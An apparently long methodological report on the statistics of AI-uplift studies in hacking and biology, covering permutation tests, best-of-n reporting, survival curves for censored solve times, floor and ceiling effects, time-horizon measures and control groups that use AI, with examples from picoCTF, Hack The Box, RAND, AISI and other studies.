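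The analysis pools all the ratings, assigns the labels "man" and "woman" at random while keeping each group its original size, and recalculates the difference between the groups. Doing this a thousand times shows how large a difference chance alone produces. Organisers of a hacking contest could run the same check with the labels "AI-assisted" and "human-only".

They could also count how many of the top places each group takes. If 10 of 100 teams are AI-assisted and AI makes no difference, on average one of them should finish in the top ten. Three or more would do so about 6 per cent of the time. Three AI-assisted teams in the top ten would be modest evidence that such teams were stronger, even if a human-only team won. But it would not show that AI was the reason unless the organisers had randomly chosen which teams could use it.

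### Reporting the best of several runs

A developer can enlarge the AI side by running the same system several times and reporting its best score. Suppose an agent is as able as each of ten professionals, and its score varies from run to run as much as scores vary between people. If it runs once, it has one chance in 11 of finishing first. If it runs ten times, its best score has ten chances in 20.

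That calculation overestimates the agent because ten runs of one model share the same training and usually the same tools, so a gap in the model's knowledge can make all ten fail. Ten people have different gaps, as the professionals' widely differing findings in the university study suggest.

Suppose that three-quarters of the variance in scores comes from lasting differences between competitors and a quarter from luck on the day. Ten runs by one model of average ability would differ only by luck, and the best of them would score about 0.8 standard deviations above the overall mean. The best of ten different competitors, with one run each, would score about 1.5 above it. Extra runs therefore raise the best score about half as much as extra competitors do.

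A study with a hundred runs can still be small, because repeated runs of one model can measure its reliability precisely but give little information about other models. Even for a single model, ten runs leave a lot of uncertainty. Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack chain in three of ten attempts, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate is 7 to 65 per cent.

An attacker who can retry easily and unnoticed needs only one success, so the best run matters more than the average. If defenders would notice a failed attempt and respond, the average is more informative. Developers should report both, along with the number of runs and whether they changed anything between runs.

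Lin and colleagues report both versions of ARTEMIS, although only the better one appears in the headline result. An appendix also lists findings under the label A0, which is not in the ranking but is almost certainly Codex rather than an unreported run. A0's valid findings add up to exactly Codex's points for severity and complexity, assuming one finding was confirmed but not exploited.

According to another appendix, the researchers designed a second version of ARTEMIS after studying how one of the strongest professionals worked. If either ranked run used that version, ARTEMIS had benefited from a competitor's work on the same network.

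### Many people and few tasks

Recruiting more people makes a result more precise only for the tasks they attempt. RAND had 157 participants but only three attack chains. Suppose a trial is large enough to measure the gain on each of three chains exactly, and the gains are 18, 2 and 1 points. The average is 7 points. As an estimate of the average gain on similar chains, it has a standard error of τ/√K, where τ is the standard deviation of the gains between chains and K is the number of chains. This gives 9.5/√3, or 5.5 points.

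With only three chains, the estimate of τ is very uncertain, so a 95 per cent interval extends 4.3 standard errors in each direction instead of 1.96, from −17 to +31 points. The calculation does not use the number of participants, so adding participants without adding chains would not narrow the interval. With 30 chains and the same spread, it would run from about 3 to 11 points.

Even this assumes that the chains are a random sample of the tasks attackers face, but researchers choose tasks they can build, score and fit into a working day.

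The university network was a single task in this sense, and its mix of machines affected the ranking. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious weakness that was easy to reach through a graphical interface. ARTEMIS, which works through text commands, missed it in its ranked runs. No professional broke into one old server, because modern browsers refused to load its login page, but both versions of ARTEMIS did. ARTEMIS might have come first on a network with more old servers and fewer graphical interfaces, or finished in the middle on one with the opposite mix.

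On Cybench, a set of CTF tasks, GPT-5 solved 18 of 37 tasks (48.6 per cent) with ARTEMIS and 17 (45.9 per cent) with the simpler CyAgent. Lin and colleagues put the difference down to chance. On the university network, however, the same two setups scored 53.2 and 19.4 points. A researcher with only the Cybench results would have concluded that the choice of setup hardly mattered.

If participants' time is limited, several short tasks may be more informative than one long one, but they don't test whether people can link many steps together.

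### Rich description or hypothesis tests

Some researchers think that uplift studies should not try to reach statistical significance. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees, none of whom had laboratory experience, a three-day task in which they had to make bacteria produce a protein. Five people, chosen at random, had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with ChatGPT completed all the steps, compared with one person without it.

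The researchers say only that this is consistent with uplift. The 40-point gap has a 95 per cent interval of about −16 to +73 points (not from the paper; calculated with a method suited to small groups). With five people per group, even five successes to none would give p = 0.008, so no result could have met the guidelines' threshold of 0.005.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation for formal hypothesis tests to make sense. They prefer detailed records of where people make mistakes and how they use AI. They add that regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer.

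Their observations revealed a problem that a completion rate would not have shown. In an earlier version of the setup, people could talk to ChatGPT and show it their equipment, but it often told them to press a red button that did not exist. Lin and colleagues also looked beyond the ranking by giving ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses it had missed. It then found each of them at least once, which suggests that its main problem was noticing the weaknesses rather than exploiting them.

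But description has sampling problems too. ARTEMIS found one of the four weaknesses with the most detailed hints and again with few hints, but missed it with a medium amount. The researchers tried each level only once, so the miss is more likely due to chance than to the extra information making the task harder. Any apparent effect of hints on the agent could easily be noise.

The Los Alamos study also illustrates why the guidelines ask researchers to pre-register a trial, which means publishing the main outcome and the analysis plan before collecting data. The size of the gap depends on the outcome:

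| Outcome | With ChatGPT | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all steps on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Completed all steps within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The paper defines success as detecting the protein, and by that measure the groups differ by one person. Romero-Severson and colleagues publish every participant's results, so readers can check this. In a less open study, researchers could report only the most striking result.

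Researchers can deal with variation between people by recruiting more of them or matching them better, so it is not a good reason to give up on testing. Even a small trial can detect a large effect. Yu and colleagues had only 20 matched pairs, and the person with AI won in 18 of them. The 95 per cent interval for how often the AI user would win in such pairs is 68 to 99 per cent. The whole interval is above 50 per cent, so the trial shows that AI users had an advantage but leaves its size uncertain.

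Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest setting the sample size by dividing one by the probability that an attacker would stop using the AI after a recent failure. For a dedicated attacker with a 1 per cent chance of giving up, that means at least 100 people with AI, so that the study can detect successful uplift that occurs about 1 per cent of the time. But how readily an attacker gives up does not determine how often successful uplift occurs. Even if both probabilities were 1 per cent, a group of 100 people would have only a 63 per cent chance of including at least one such success. A 95 per cent chance would require about 300 people.

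The guidelines also have practical problems. Under them, researchers with no better estimate should plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. At the 0.005 threshold and 80 per cent power, that takes roughly 170 to 300 people per group, more than RAND had in its whole trial. The guidelines also acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

A large trial can still be inconclusive if it uses the wrong outcome. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* followed 153 people for eight weeks. Of those with language models, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, against 6.6 per cent of those with just the internet, a difference of about one person. Pooling the results of the individual tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold increase in success with AI, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The pooled estimate is more informative than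 the completion rates, which supports Romero-Severson and colleagues' advice to divide a task into segments and measure each one. But it is evidence about the effect of AI only because the researchers assigned people at random.

The best argument against very large trials is that they take too long. RAND's trial ended in January 2026 and its results appeared in May, but according to Sperisen and colleagues, coding agents could already solve the same challenges by April. A trial with 1,800 people would probably have taken longer. Descriptions go out of date just as fast, however. The red-button problem disappeared when the Los Alamos researchers switched to ChatGPT o1.

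The two positions are closer than they sound, since the guidelines also recommend screen recordings, chat logs and interviews. A study with ten people is a good way to find faulty instructions and tasks that are too easy before paying for a larger trial. But developers do make yes-or-no decisions about releasing models, and a study that small cannot show whether uplift is large, small or absent. For that they need a randomised comparison with a main outcome chosen in advance, enough people to detect the smallest effect that would change the decision, and enough tasks for the result to apply beyond those in the trial.

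## Tasks that nobody solves and clocks that run out

Researchers can recruit hundreds of people and still learn little from a task that none of them solves. Time limits also restrict what they can learn. If somebody is still working when an eight-hour session ends, the researchers know only that this person needed more than eight hours. Statisticians call this a censored time. Leaving censored times out of the analysis can make AI look harmful when it helps.

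### Average times among people who finish

Suppose researchers randomly assign 20 people to work with or without AI and give each of them 480 minutes for the same challenge.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who solved it | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Their times in minutes | 60, 90, 120 | 60, 80, 100, 150, 200, 240, 300 |
| Median among solvers | 90 | 150 |
| Average, counting each failure as 480 | 363 | 257 |

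The median time among solvers is an hour longer with AI, but this compares the best three of ten people without AI to the best seven of ten with it. The four slowest solvers with AI took between 150 and 300 minutes, and similar people in the control group probably failed. If those four had also failed, the AI group's median would have been 80 minutes, and AI would have appeared to speed people up, even though it had helped fewer of them solve the challenge.

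It is fairer to compare how long the same share of each group took to solve the challenge. Three in ten people in each group had solved it by minute 120 without AI and by minute 100 with AI. Half of the AI users had solved it by minute 200. Fewer than half of the control group solved it within 480 minutes, so that group's median time is above 480 minutes.

Leaving out failures also shrinks samples that may already be tiny. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) studies people learning through CTF challenges. For one challenge, it bases the beginners' solve rate on four people and their solve time on three. For advanced participants, it bases the solve rate on three people and the average solve time on only one.

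### Survival curves

Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They use a survival curve, which in a hacking trial shows the share of people who have not yet solved the task at each moment. The curve starts at 100 per cent and drops whenever somebody solves the task. The usual formula, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, multiplies together one factor for each solve time up to time t:

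S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the number of people who solve the task at the i-th solve time, and nᵢ is the number still working just before that time. *Too much information* (2022), a study of programs that solve logic problems, applies the formula to programs that researchers stopped early. If nobody leaves early, the result is the share of people who have not solved the task. In the control group above, that share is 90 per cent after minute 60, 80 per cent after minute 90 and 70 per cent from minute 120.

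The formula is more useful when people leave early. Suppose one of the seven unsuccessful control participants had to leave at minute 100 for a dentist's appointment. That person counts for the first 100 minutes but not afterwards, so seven people are still working just before minute 120. When one of them solves the challenge at minute 120, the curve drops from 80 per cent to 80 × 6/7, or about 69 per cent.

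This is reasonable only if people who leave would have done about as well as those who stay. That is plausible for someone who leaves for a dentist's appointment, but not for someone who quits in frustration. Giving up is an outcome of the trial, so researchers should normally count a person who quits as still unsuccessful at the time limit.

To get the average time up to the limit, researchers add up the area under the curve:

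- Without AI: 60 × 1 + 30 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.8 + 360 × 0.7 = 363 minutes
- With AI: 60 × 1 + 20 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.7 + 50 × 0.6 + 40 × 0.5 + 60 × 0.4 + 180 × 0.3 = 257 minutes

Each term is the length of a flat stretch of the curve times its height. The results match the averages in the table because nobody left early. They depend heavily on the time limit:

| Limit in minutes | Average without AI | Average with AI | Difference |
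|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 111 | 108 | 3 |
| 300 | 237 | 203 | 34 |
| 480 | 363 | 257 | 106 |

Of the 106-minute difference, 72 minutes come from the last three hours, when nobody in either group solved anything, and arise only because more AI users had already finished. The average therefore depends on both how often people succeeded and how quickly, so dividing 363 by 257 does not show that AI makes people work 1.4 times as fast.

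*Playtime Measurement with Survival Analysis* (Viljanen, Airola and colleagues, 2017) uses these methods to study how long people keep playing a mobile game. It notes that the methods also provide confidence intervals, which are especially important when time and participants are limited. In the hacking example, the 95 per cent interval for the time saved runs from about −60 to +275 minutes. A log-rank test, which compares the two whole curves, gives p = 0.14. Handling the failures correctly reverses the apparent result, but ten people per group are too few to show that AI helped.

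### When a simpler score is enough

If everyone has the same time limit and nobody leaves early, researchers can record each failure as taking the full limit and compute an ordinary average. If they only want to know whether people can do the task, counting how many solve it is enough. Counts are also better when only two or three people solve the task, because so few times give little information about speed.

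A penalty score counts each failure as a multiple of the time limit. Contests between automated problem-solving programs often use twice the limit. In the example, that would give averages of 699 without AI and 401 with it. Such a score can be used to rank groups, but it isn't an estimate of how long anyone would have taken.

The size of the penalty can also decide which group looks faster. Suppose that five of ten people in one group solve a challenge in 10 minutes each, while six of ten in another group solve it in 400. If each failure counts as twice the 480-minute limit, the first group has the lower average time, 485 minutes to 624. If each failure counts as ten times the limit, the second group does, 2,160 minutes to 2,405. Researchers should therefore choose the penalty before they see the results.

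### How much faster RAND's participants were

Aguirre and colleagues report speed-ups of 2.2 times for novices and 1.4 times for technical participants, but these figures leave out everyone who failed. If AI enabled slower people to finish, as in the invented trial, the figures understate how much it sped up people who would have finished anyway.

The error could also make AI look more helpful than it is. Suppose that without AI, three novices finish in 100 minutes each and three others in 340, for an average of 220. With AI, the first three still take 100 minutes, but the other three give up after the model refuses to help. Finishers are now 2.2 times faster on average, although AI sped nobody up. This can't fully explain the result on RAND's easiest attack chain, where more people finished with AI, but refusals were common enough that it could have affected the results on some challenges.

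Completion of the easiest chain rose more among novices, so AI probably changed the mix of finishers more in that tier. That difference may explain part of the gap between the tiers (2.2 versus 1.4).

A rough calculation (not RAND's) shows how much the result could change if everyone were included. Suppose again that each condition had 39 novices, of whom 12 finished without AI and 19 with it. If finishers took an average of 220 minutes without AI and 100 with it, and everyone else worked for the full 480, the average time spent by all novices would be 400 minutes without AI and 295 with it. Finishers would be 2.2 times faster with AI, but the average for all novices would fall by only about a quarter. To work out the real figure, readers would need the number of finishers and the time each of the others spent.

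### What zero solves can hide

A floor effect occurs when a task is so hard that nearly everyone fails, with or without AI. Suppose each person has a chance p of solving it. The chance that 39 people all fail is:

(1 − p)³⁹

If each person independently has a probability p of solving a task, the chance that none of 39 people solves it is (1 − p)^39. This chance falls to 5 per cent when p is 7.4 per cent, so zero solves among 39 people is consistent with a true solve rate of up to about 7 per cent. (A two-sided 95 per cent interval, which leaves 2.5 per cent at the upper end, would reach 9 per cent.) Dividing three by the number of people gives a quick estimate of the 7 per cent limit.

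AI may therefore improve people's chances even when nobody in either group solves the task. If AI raised the true solve rate from 1 to 5 per cent, two groups of 39 would both have no solves about 9 per cent of the time. Among 10,000 people attempting the task, the same change would mean 500 successes instead of 100. Having no solves in either group does rule out large gains, though. If AI raised the rate to 20 per cent, the chance that all 39 AI users would fail would be about one in 6,000.

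On RAND's harder chains, people's scores bunched near the bottom with or without AI (a floor effect). Sperisen and colleagues later tested coding agents on the same tasks, which were too easy to distinguish one strong system from another.

### Credit for getting part of the way

Partial credit can reveal differences that completion rates hide, such as the novices' gains on the first questions of RAND's attack chains.

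But partial credit can change the task. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) divides each of 40 professional-level CTF tasks into subtasks with their own questions and answers. One question is which file contains a particular weakness, so the agent learns from it that the weakness exists and is in a file. The paper therefore separately reports performance without these questions.

Their scoring can also give the same partial score to a system that finds the flag and one that doesn't. In one example, GPT-4o scored 80 per cent by answering four of five questions correctly, including the last one, which asked for the flag. Another system could get 80 per cent by answering the first four questions and never finding the flag.

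Counting steps can also exaggerate progress if the later steps are harder. In a comparison of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, AISI reports that the best single run completed 22 of 32 steps (69 per cent) on a simulated company network. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours for all 32 steps, and the completed steps account for roughly 6 of those hours (43 per cent). By these estimates, the completed steps would take an expert about 16 minutes each on average, and the remaining ones 48 minutes.

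Weighting steps by time is probably more informative, but the times are uncertain too. AISI's April 2026 account of the same chain estimated 20 hours instead of 14. Researchers can avoid choosing weights by reporting how many people reached each step and how many completed the chain. Readers could then see, for example, that AI moved everyone from step three to step six but that nobody got past step seven.

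### Tasks that are too easy

A ceiling effect is the opposite of a floor effect. If 95 per cent of people solve a task without AI, the uplift cannot exceed 5 percentage points, however good the AI is. Solve times are most useful on such tasks, because few of them are censored. AI might halve the time people need while barely changing how many succeed.

A task's solve rate can go from 0% to 100% between two generations of models. AISI reports that on its Zero Energy network, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. These results show that the newer models are better at this task, but not whether one of the two is better than the other, or whether they could have broken into a much better defended network.

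### Unsolved tasks in averages and ratios

Most studies combine several tasks, and the unsolved ones can distort the combined result. Suppose people solve an average of 4 out of 20 challenges without AI and 5 with it, and nobody solves 8 of the challenges. Uplift is 5 percentage points over all 20 challenges. If researchers drop the 8 unsolved ones, uplift rises to about 8 percentage points, although AI still increases the number solved by a quarter.

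Researchers also have to separate failures from tasks that people never tried. For each of two challenges in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, 13 people answered the questionnaire but only 4 said they had tried it. If two of those four had solved it, the solve rate would have been 50 per cent among those who tried and 15 per cent among those who answered.

Ratios are even more sensitive to hard tasks. In this invented trial, 100 people without AI and 100 with it attempt three tasks:

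| Task | Solved without AI | Solved with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 88 | 1.1 |
| Medium | 40 | 60 | 1.5 |
| Hard | 1 | 8 | 8.0 |

The ratio of means divides the average solve rate with AI, 52 per cent, by the average without it, 40.3 per cent, which gives 1.29. The mean of ratios is the average of the last column, 3.53. The same six numbers could therefore be reported as AI raising performance by 29 per cent or multiplying it by three and a half.

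The second figure depends almost entirely on the one person who solved the hard task without AI:

| Unaided people who solved the hard task | Ratio of means | Mean of ratios |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.30 | Cannot be calculated |
| 1 | 1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 2.20 |

If nobody solves the hard task without AI, its ratio can't be calculated because the denominator is zero. Dropping the task gives a mean ratio of 1.30 but leaves out the task where AI made the largest relative difference. Some analysts instead add a small number to every count. The result then depends on an arbitrary choice, since adding 0.5 gives a mean ratio of 6.5 and adding 1 gives 3.9.

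The mean of ratios can make either group look better, depending on which group's results are divided by the other's. Suppose AI doubles the number of solvers on one task, from 20 to 40, and halves it on another, from 40 to 20. Dividing the AI results by the unaided results gives ratios of 2 and 0.5, with a mean of 1.25, so people seem to do 25 per cent better with AI. Dividing the unaided results by the AI results also gives a mean of 1.25, so people seem to do 25 per cent better without it. The ratio of means is 1 either way.

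The ratio of means is therefore the better default, although it gives little weight to hard tasks, which may matter most for judging danger. Publishing the number of attempts and solves for each task lets readers see the results on hard tasks too. Readers need these counts to interpret claims such as SecurityBrief UK's report of a 3.2-fold solve-rate advantage in the NeuroGrid contest.

### The first team to solve a task

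Researchers also use human solve times to describe how hard a task is for an AI system. Cybench gives each task a first-solve time, which is how long it took for the first team in the original contest to submit the flag. These times run from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Without subtask questions to guide them, the best models in 2024 could solve only tasks with a first-solve time of 11 minutes or less.

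First-solve times are cheap to collect and seem to put tasks in roughly the right order, since most of the models' attempts at tasks up to 11 minutes succeeded. But they are not typical human times. The fastest of many teams sets the figure, so it tends to be shorter in a larger contest even if the task is the same. Suppose that half of all teams would solve a task within four hours, and that solve times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale on which one standard deviation is a factor of two:

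| Teams attempting the task | Typical first-solve time |
|---|---|
| 10 | 83 minutes |
| 100 | 42 minutes |
| 1,000 | 25 minutes |

A first-solve time can also overstate how long a task takes. If teams start with other challenges and the first to solve this one opens it six hours into the contest, an hour's work is recorded as seven hours. The time can understate the effort when teammates split up the work, because an hour on the clock may then represent several hours of work. A task that nobody solves has no first-solve time, so a benchmark that requires one leaves out the hardest tasks.

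Petrov and Volkov instead measure difficulty by the effort of a median contest participant, and report that AI agents could reliably solve challenges that took that participant an hour or less. This measure is closer to what most readers mean by human difficulty. But if fewer than half of the participants would solve a challenge in the time available, the median time is itself censored.

### Time horizons in hacking

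METR turned human task times into a widely used measure of AI progress. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured in human time, that the model completes half the time. They fit this curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's horizon, and β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model has a 67 per cent chance of solving a one-hour task and a 20 per cent chance of solving an eight-hour task.

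For most tasks, t is the geometric mean of the times of people who succeeded. Kwa and colleagues used 286 successful attempts out of roughly 460 at longer tasks, although the paper's main text gives the total as 558. They left out the failures partly because measuring how success rises with time would have taken many more attempts. They also thought many people had failed for reasons that don't apply to AI, such as boredom or lack of expertise. The pay scheme encouraged people to give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

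Those reasons are sensible, and they also make an ordinary survival curve a poor substitute, because people who gave up probably differed from those who continued. But leaving out the failures can make a hard task look short. In the invented trial, the three people who succeeded without AI took 60, 90 and 120 minutes, a geometric mean of about 87. The task would be counted as taking 87 minutes, although seven out of ten people failed to solve it in eight hours.

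Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this bias makes task lengths too short and so underestimates the models, especially on long tasks, where people often succeeded less than half the time. They also applied the horizon method to the human participants, whom they paid for up to eight hours per task, and found a horizon of only about 1.5 hours. They think the pay scheme made this figure artificially low.

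Another bias makes task lengths too long, and it may not cancel out the first. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that the people METR times know less about each task's background than professionals know about their daily work. In a small test on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

Human times are usually even less reliable in offensive security. Peters (2025), in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, applied METR's method to five sets of tasks and found a 50 per cent horizon of six minutes for the best models. METR's figure for software tasks was about ten times as long. Only Cybench had recorded human times, and these were first-solve times. Peters used them as the main reference for estimating, with help from AI, how long the other CTF tasks would take, and agreed in a reply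 to a reader that this could explain a significant part of the gap.

If every human time is too short by the same factor, so is the horizon. In the invented contest with 100 teams, the typical team takes 5.7 times as long as the fastest. Multiplying all of Peters's times by that factor would raise the horizon from 6 minutes to 34. It wouldn't change Peters's estimate that the horizon doubles about every five months. But if the times for long tasks are too short by a larger factor than the others, the growth rate will be wrong too.

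Peters's follow-up plan, *extending cyber task horizons* (2025), proposed paying a security expert to estimate task times and checking the estimates against first-solve times where possible. A 2026 study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, involved ten professional security experts and 291 tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50 per cent horizons of about three hours. The study used METR's method, so this figure also depends on how the study handled failed human attempts.

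AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks it uses for time horizons and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* warns that the estimates could be too high or too low. Only six of the tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human times for them. AISI reports the horizon for 80 per cent success, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. That figure can't be compared directly with Lyptus's three hours, which is for 50 per cent success. METR found 80 per cent horizons to be four to six times shorter than 50 per cent ones for the same models.

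Another way to fill in missing human times is to ask a language model. *BRIDGE* (2026), a study that predicts human times from the performance of AI models, includes a prompt for estimating how many minutes an experienced security researcher would need for a Cybench task. The prompt contains reference points, such as 300 to 600 minutes for expert challenges with complex attack chains, so the answers partly reflect those numbers. Such estimates may be useful for sorting tasks, but they are not a human baseline.

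AI systems also have limits, usually on tokens rather than time. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon in the Lyptus study rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers allowed ten million tokens per task instead of two million. AISI warns that evaluations with too small a budget underestimate a model's horizon. Researchers can treat a run that uses up its budget as censored and draw a survival curve with tokens in place of minutes.

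AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens when it calculates horizons. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Even with it, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and it also solved the sixth every time when AISI removed the limit.

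## When the human comparison group changes or uses AI

Human baselines from different years can measure different things, even if the contest and its rules stay the same. People working without chatbots set the first-solve times in a 2021 contest, but an AI agent that somebody started and left running may have set one in 2026.

### Six years of picoCTF

picoCTF is a yearly contest run by Carnegie Mellon University, mostly for students. In an April 2026 white paper, CyLab Academy reports that hard challenges used to have an average solve rate of 5 to 7 per cent, but that the rate rose above 18 per cent in 2026. The median time before any team solved a hard challenge had been between 40 and 340 minutes in earlier years, and it fell to 5. The top fifty teams all solved everything, so only speed separated them.

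| Year | Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6 to 50 | Points between 1st and 50th place | Teams finishing within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 71% | 5,150 | 0% |
| 2022 | 92% | 1,000 | 0% |
| 2023 | 79% | 1,800 | 4% |
| 2024 | 88% | 1,500 | 6% |
| 2025 | 81% | 1,500 | 0% |
| 2026 | 100% | 0 | 18% |

The organisers cut the contest from 14 days to 10 in 2025, which should have made it harder to finish. The 2022 points gap isn't comparable with the other gaps because that contest had more challenges.

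Teams near the top solved a smaller share of the hard challenges in 2025 than in 2022, although ChatGPT came out between those two contests. The share then jumped in 2026. If AI caused the jump, it probably took newer reasoning models and agents, not just chatbots.

The fall in first-solve time to five minutes is weak evidence about typical players, because that time depends only on the fastest team. A few teams running agents could have caused it. The solve rate covers many more people, but it depends on which teams the organisers count. CyLab Academy reports 2,978 teams for 2026, and Anthropic's account of the 2025 contest reports 10,460. If both counts followed the same rules and the solve rates are shares of all teams, 6 per cent of the 2025 field is about 630 teams and 18 per cent of the 2026 field is about 540. This calculation is in neither source. The rate could then have tripled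 because weaker teams stayed away, without any increase in the number of solvers.

The two organisations may well have counted differently, but other results are harder to explain that way. Nearly half of active first-time players solved at least one hard challenge in 2026, compared with 20 to 26 per cent in 2021, 2023 and 2024. Half of the American middle and high school teams solved at least one, up from about a fifth in 2025.

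### The case for AI as the cause

CyLab Academy did not observe which tools people used for each solve. It infers that AI is the most plausible main cause by rejecting three other explanations.

- **Easier challenges.** The organisers say that they kept the difficulty stable and used kinds of weakness that had once taken days to exploit. This relies on their own judgement of difficulty. Repeating a few unpublished challenges each year would test it.
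- **Leaked flags.** In earlier contests, leaks produced late bursts of solves among weaker teams. In 2026 the fast solves began as soon as the contest opened, on new challenges, and included the best teams. This is good evidence against leaks.
- **Stronger players.** CyLab Academy argues that a more talented field would have improved across the board, whereas newcomers did better and returning players slipped relative to the field. But talented newcomers would push returning players down the ranking, so this pattern doesn't rule them out.

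There is also some direct evidence of AI use. The logs record automated scanning and wrong flags submitted faster than a person could type them. Some players told the organisers that their agents had found fake flags on websites and submitted them without checking. These cases show that some people used agents, but not how many of the top fifty teams did.

AI is still the most likely explanation, given how fast the first solves came and how many groups improved at once. But nobody knows what share of the 2026 field worked without it. An AI system's percentile rank in that field would partly compare it with other AI systems.

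### Returning players and their percentiles

CyLab Academy also followed people who came back on the same account. Of the 800 who played in 2021 and again in 2022, 84 per cent improved their score percentile, compared with only 41 per cent of the 3,824 whose second contest came after 2023. Chance can't explain the 43-percentage-point gap in groups this large. Its 95 per cent confidence interval, which is not in the white paper, is about 40 to 46 points.

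Another problem with the comparison is that a player's percentile can fall even as the player improves. Suppose someone solves 10 challenges and beats 70 of 100 players, then solves 15 the next year but beats only 50 because the others improved more. The comparison counts that person as not having improved.

The earlier group also comes from a single pair of contests, and 2022 was unusual, with more challenges and a larger beginner track. If returning players kept pace with the field, luck alone would move about half of them up and half down. The later figure of 41 per cent is fairly close to half, but the earlier 84 per cent is much further away. It may therefore reflect the unusual contest in 2022 more than what was typical before AI.

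CyLab Academy acknowledges that the later group probably includes a broader, less specialised mix of people, and that a stronger field makes it harder to rise in the rankings. It thinks the stronger field alone can't explain such a big gap, and suggests that some players relied on AI without learning the underlying skills. That may be true, but these percentiles can't show whether it is. One way to test it would be to ask returning players to solve challenges in a supervised room without AI.

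### Declared agents near the top of the ranking

Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, a contest for companies' security teams, gives a partial view of who used AI. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that 54 teams had accounts designated for AI agents, including 17 of the top 25 teams and 33 of the top 100. That works out to 68 per cent of the top 25 and 21 per cent of the next 75.

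This does not show that agents improved those teams' results, because companies with strong security staff may also have the money and expertise to build agents, and could have finished near the top without them. Help Net Security remarks that the people who used agents were those who least needed help. Hack The Box itself warns that the association does not prove cause.

Having an agent account also doesn't show how much a team used AI. Only 46 of the 93 agent accounts were active, so at least eight of the 54 teams had no active agent. Agent accounts made up 2.7 per cent of registered accounts and earned 4.6 per cent of the points. People on any team could have used a chatbot from their own accounts, so the teams without agent accounts are not a human-only comparison group.

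Earlier results would help separate the effect of agents from the strength of the teams. Hack The Box could check whether, among teams that finished in similar places in 2025, those that added an agent in 2026 rose further than the rest. Teams that adopted agents might still have improved in other ways, so giving agent accounts to randomly chosen teams would be a better test.

Changes over time are also inconclusive. The number of teams that solved every challenge rose from 2 in 2024 to 3 in 2025 and 15 in 2026, which suggests a jump in the last year. But the median recorded solve came 1,564 minutes into the contest in 2024, 978 in 2025 and 827 in 2026, so about 80 per cent of that fall had happened by 2025. The challenges and the competitors also changed from year to year.

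### Control groups that use AI

Contest organisers can only guess who used AI, but researchers running a trial can try to control its use. In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. The 16 studies they discussed covered biology, cybersecurity, software and other subjects, and had a median of 110 participants. One interviewee expected cheating to be a much bigger problem than in drug trials. Patients in a drug trial's control group usually can't get the drug, but anyone with a phone can use a chatbot.

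As explained earlier, AI use among controls shrinks the measured uplift. It also makes the trial more expensive, because halving the measured uplift roughly quadruples the number of participants needed to detect it. In this invented example, AI adds 20 percentage points and everyone in the AI group uses it:

| Controls who use AI | Measured uplift | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 points | 1× |
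| 10% | 18 points | 1.2× |
| 25% | 15 points | 1.8× |
| 50% | 10 points | 4× |
| 95% | 1 point | 400× |

The last row is plausible if researchers let controls work as they normally do. In the survey by Yu and colleagues, 159 of 167 people with penetration-testing experience (95 per cent) had used language models for it in the past year. The survey spread through security communities and personal contacts, so the true share may be lower, but professionals who never use AI are probably unusual now.

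Strict controls therefore have a drawback too, because testers who normally rely on AI may do worse without it than they did before adopting it. The unaided score then understates what people could do in, say, 2021, and the trial overstates how much AI adds to that older level of skill. The trial would still correctly measure how much worse these testers do today without AI.

Researchers can lend participants locked-down laptops, block AI websites and monitor what people do, as Yu and colleagues did with screen recordings. The interviewees also suggested letting participants admit after the trial, without penalty, that they used AI. These answers are best used to estimate how many controls used AI, because excluding rule-breakers can bias the results. Paying more for good results makes volunteers more like motivated attackers, but it also gives controls a reason to cheat.

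### People who refuse to work without AI

Some people won't join a trial if they might have to work without AI. METR (2026) found this when it repeated its trial with software developers. The new study had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, with each task randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. More developers declined to take part than before, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them unaided. One participant finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

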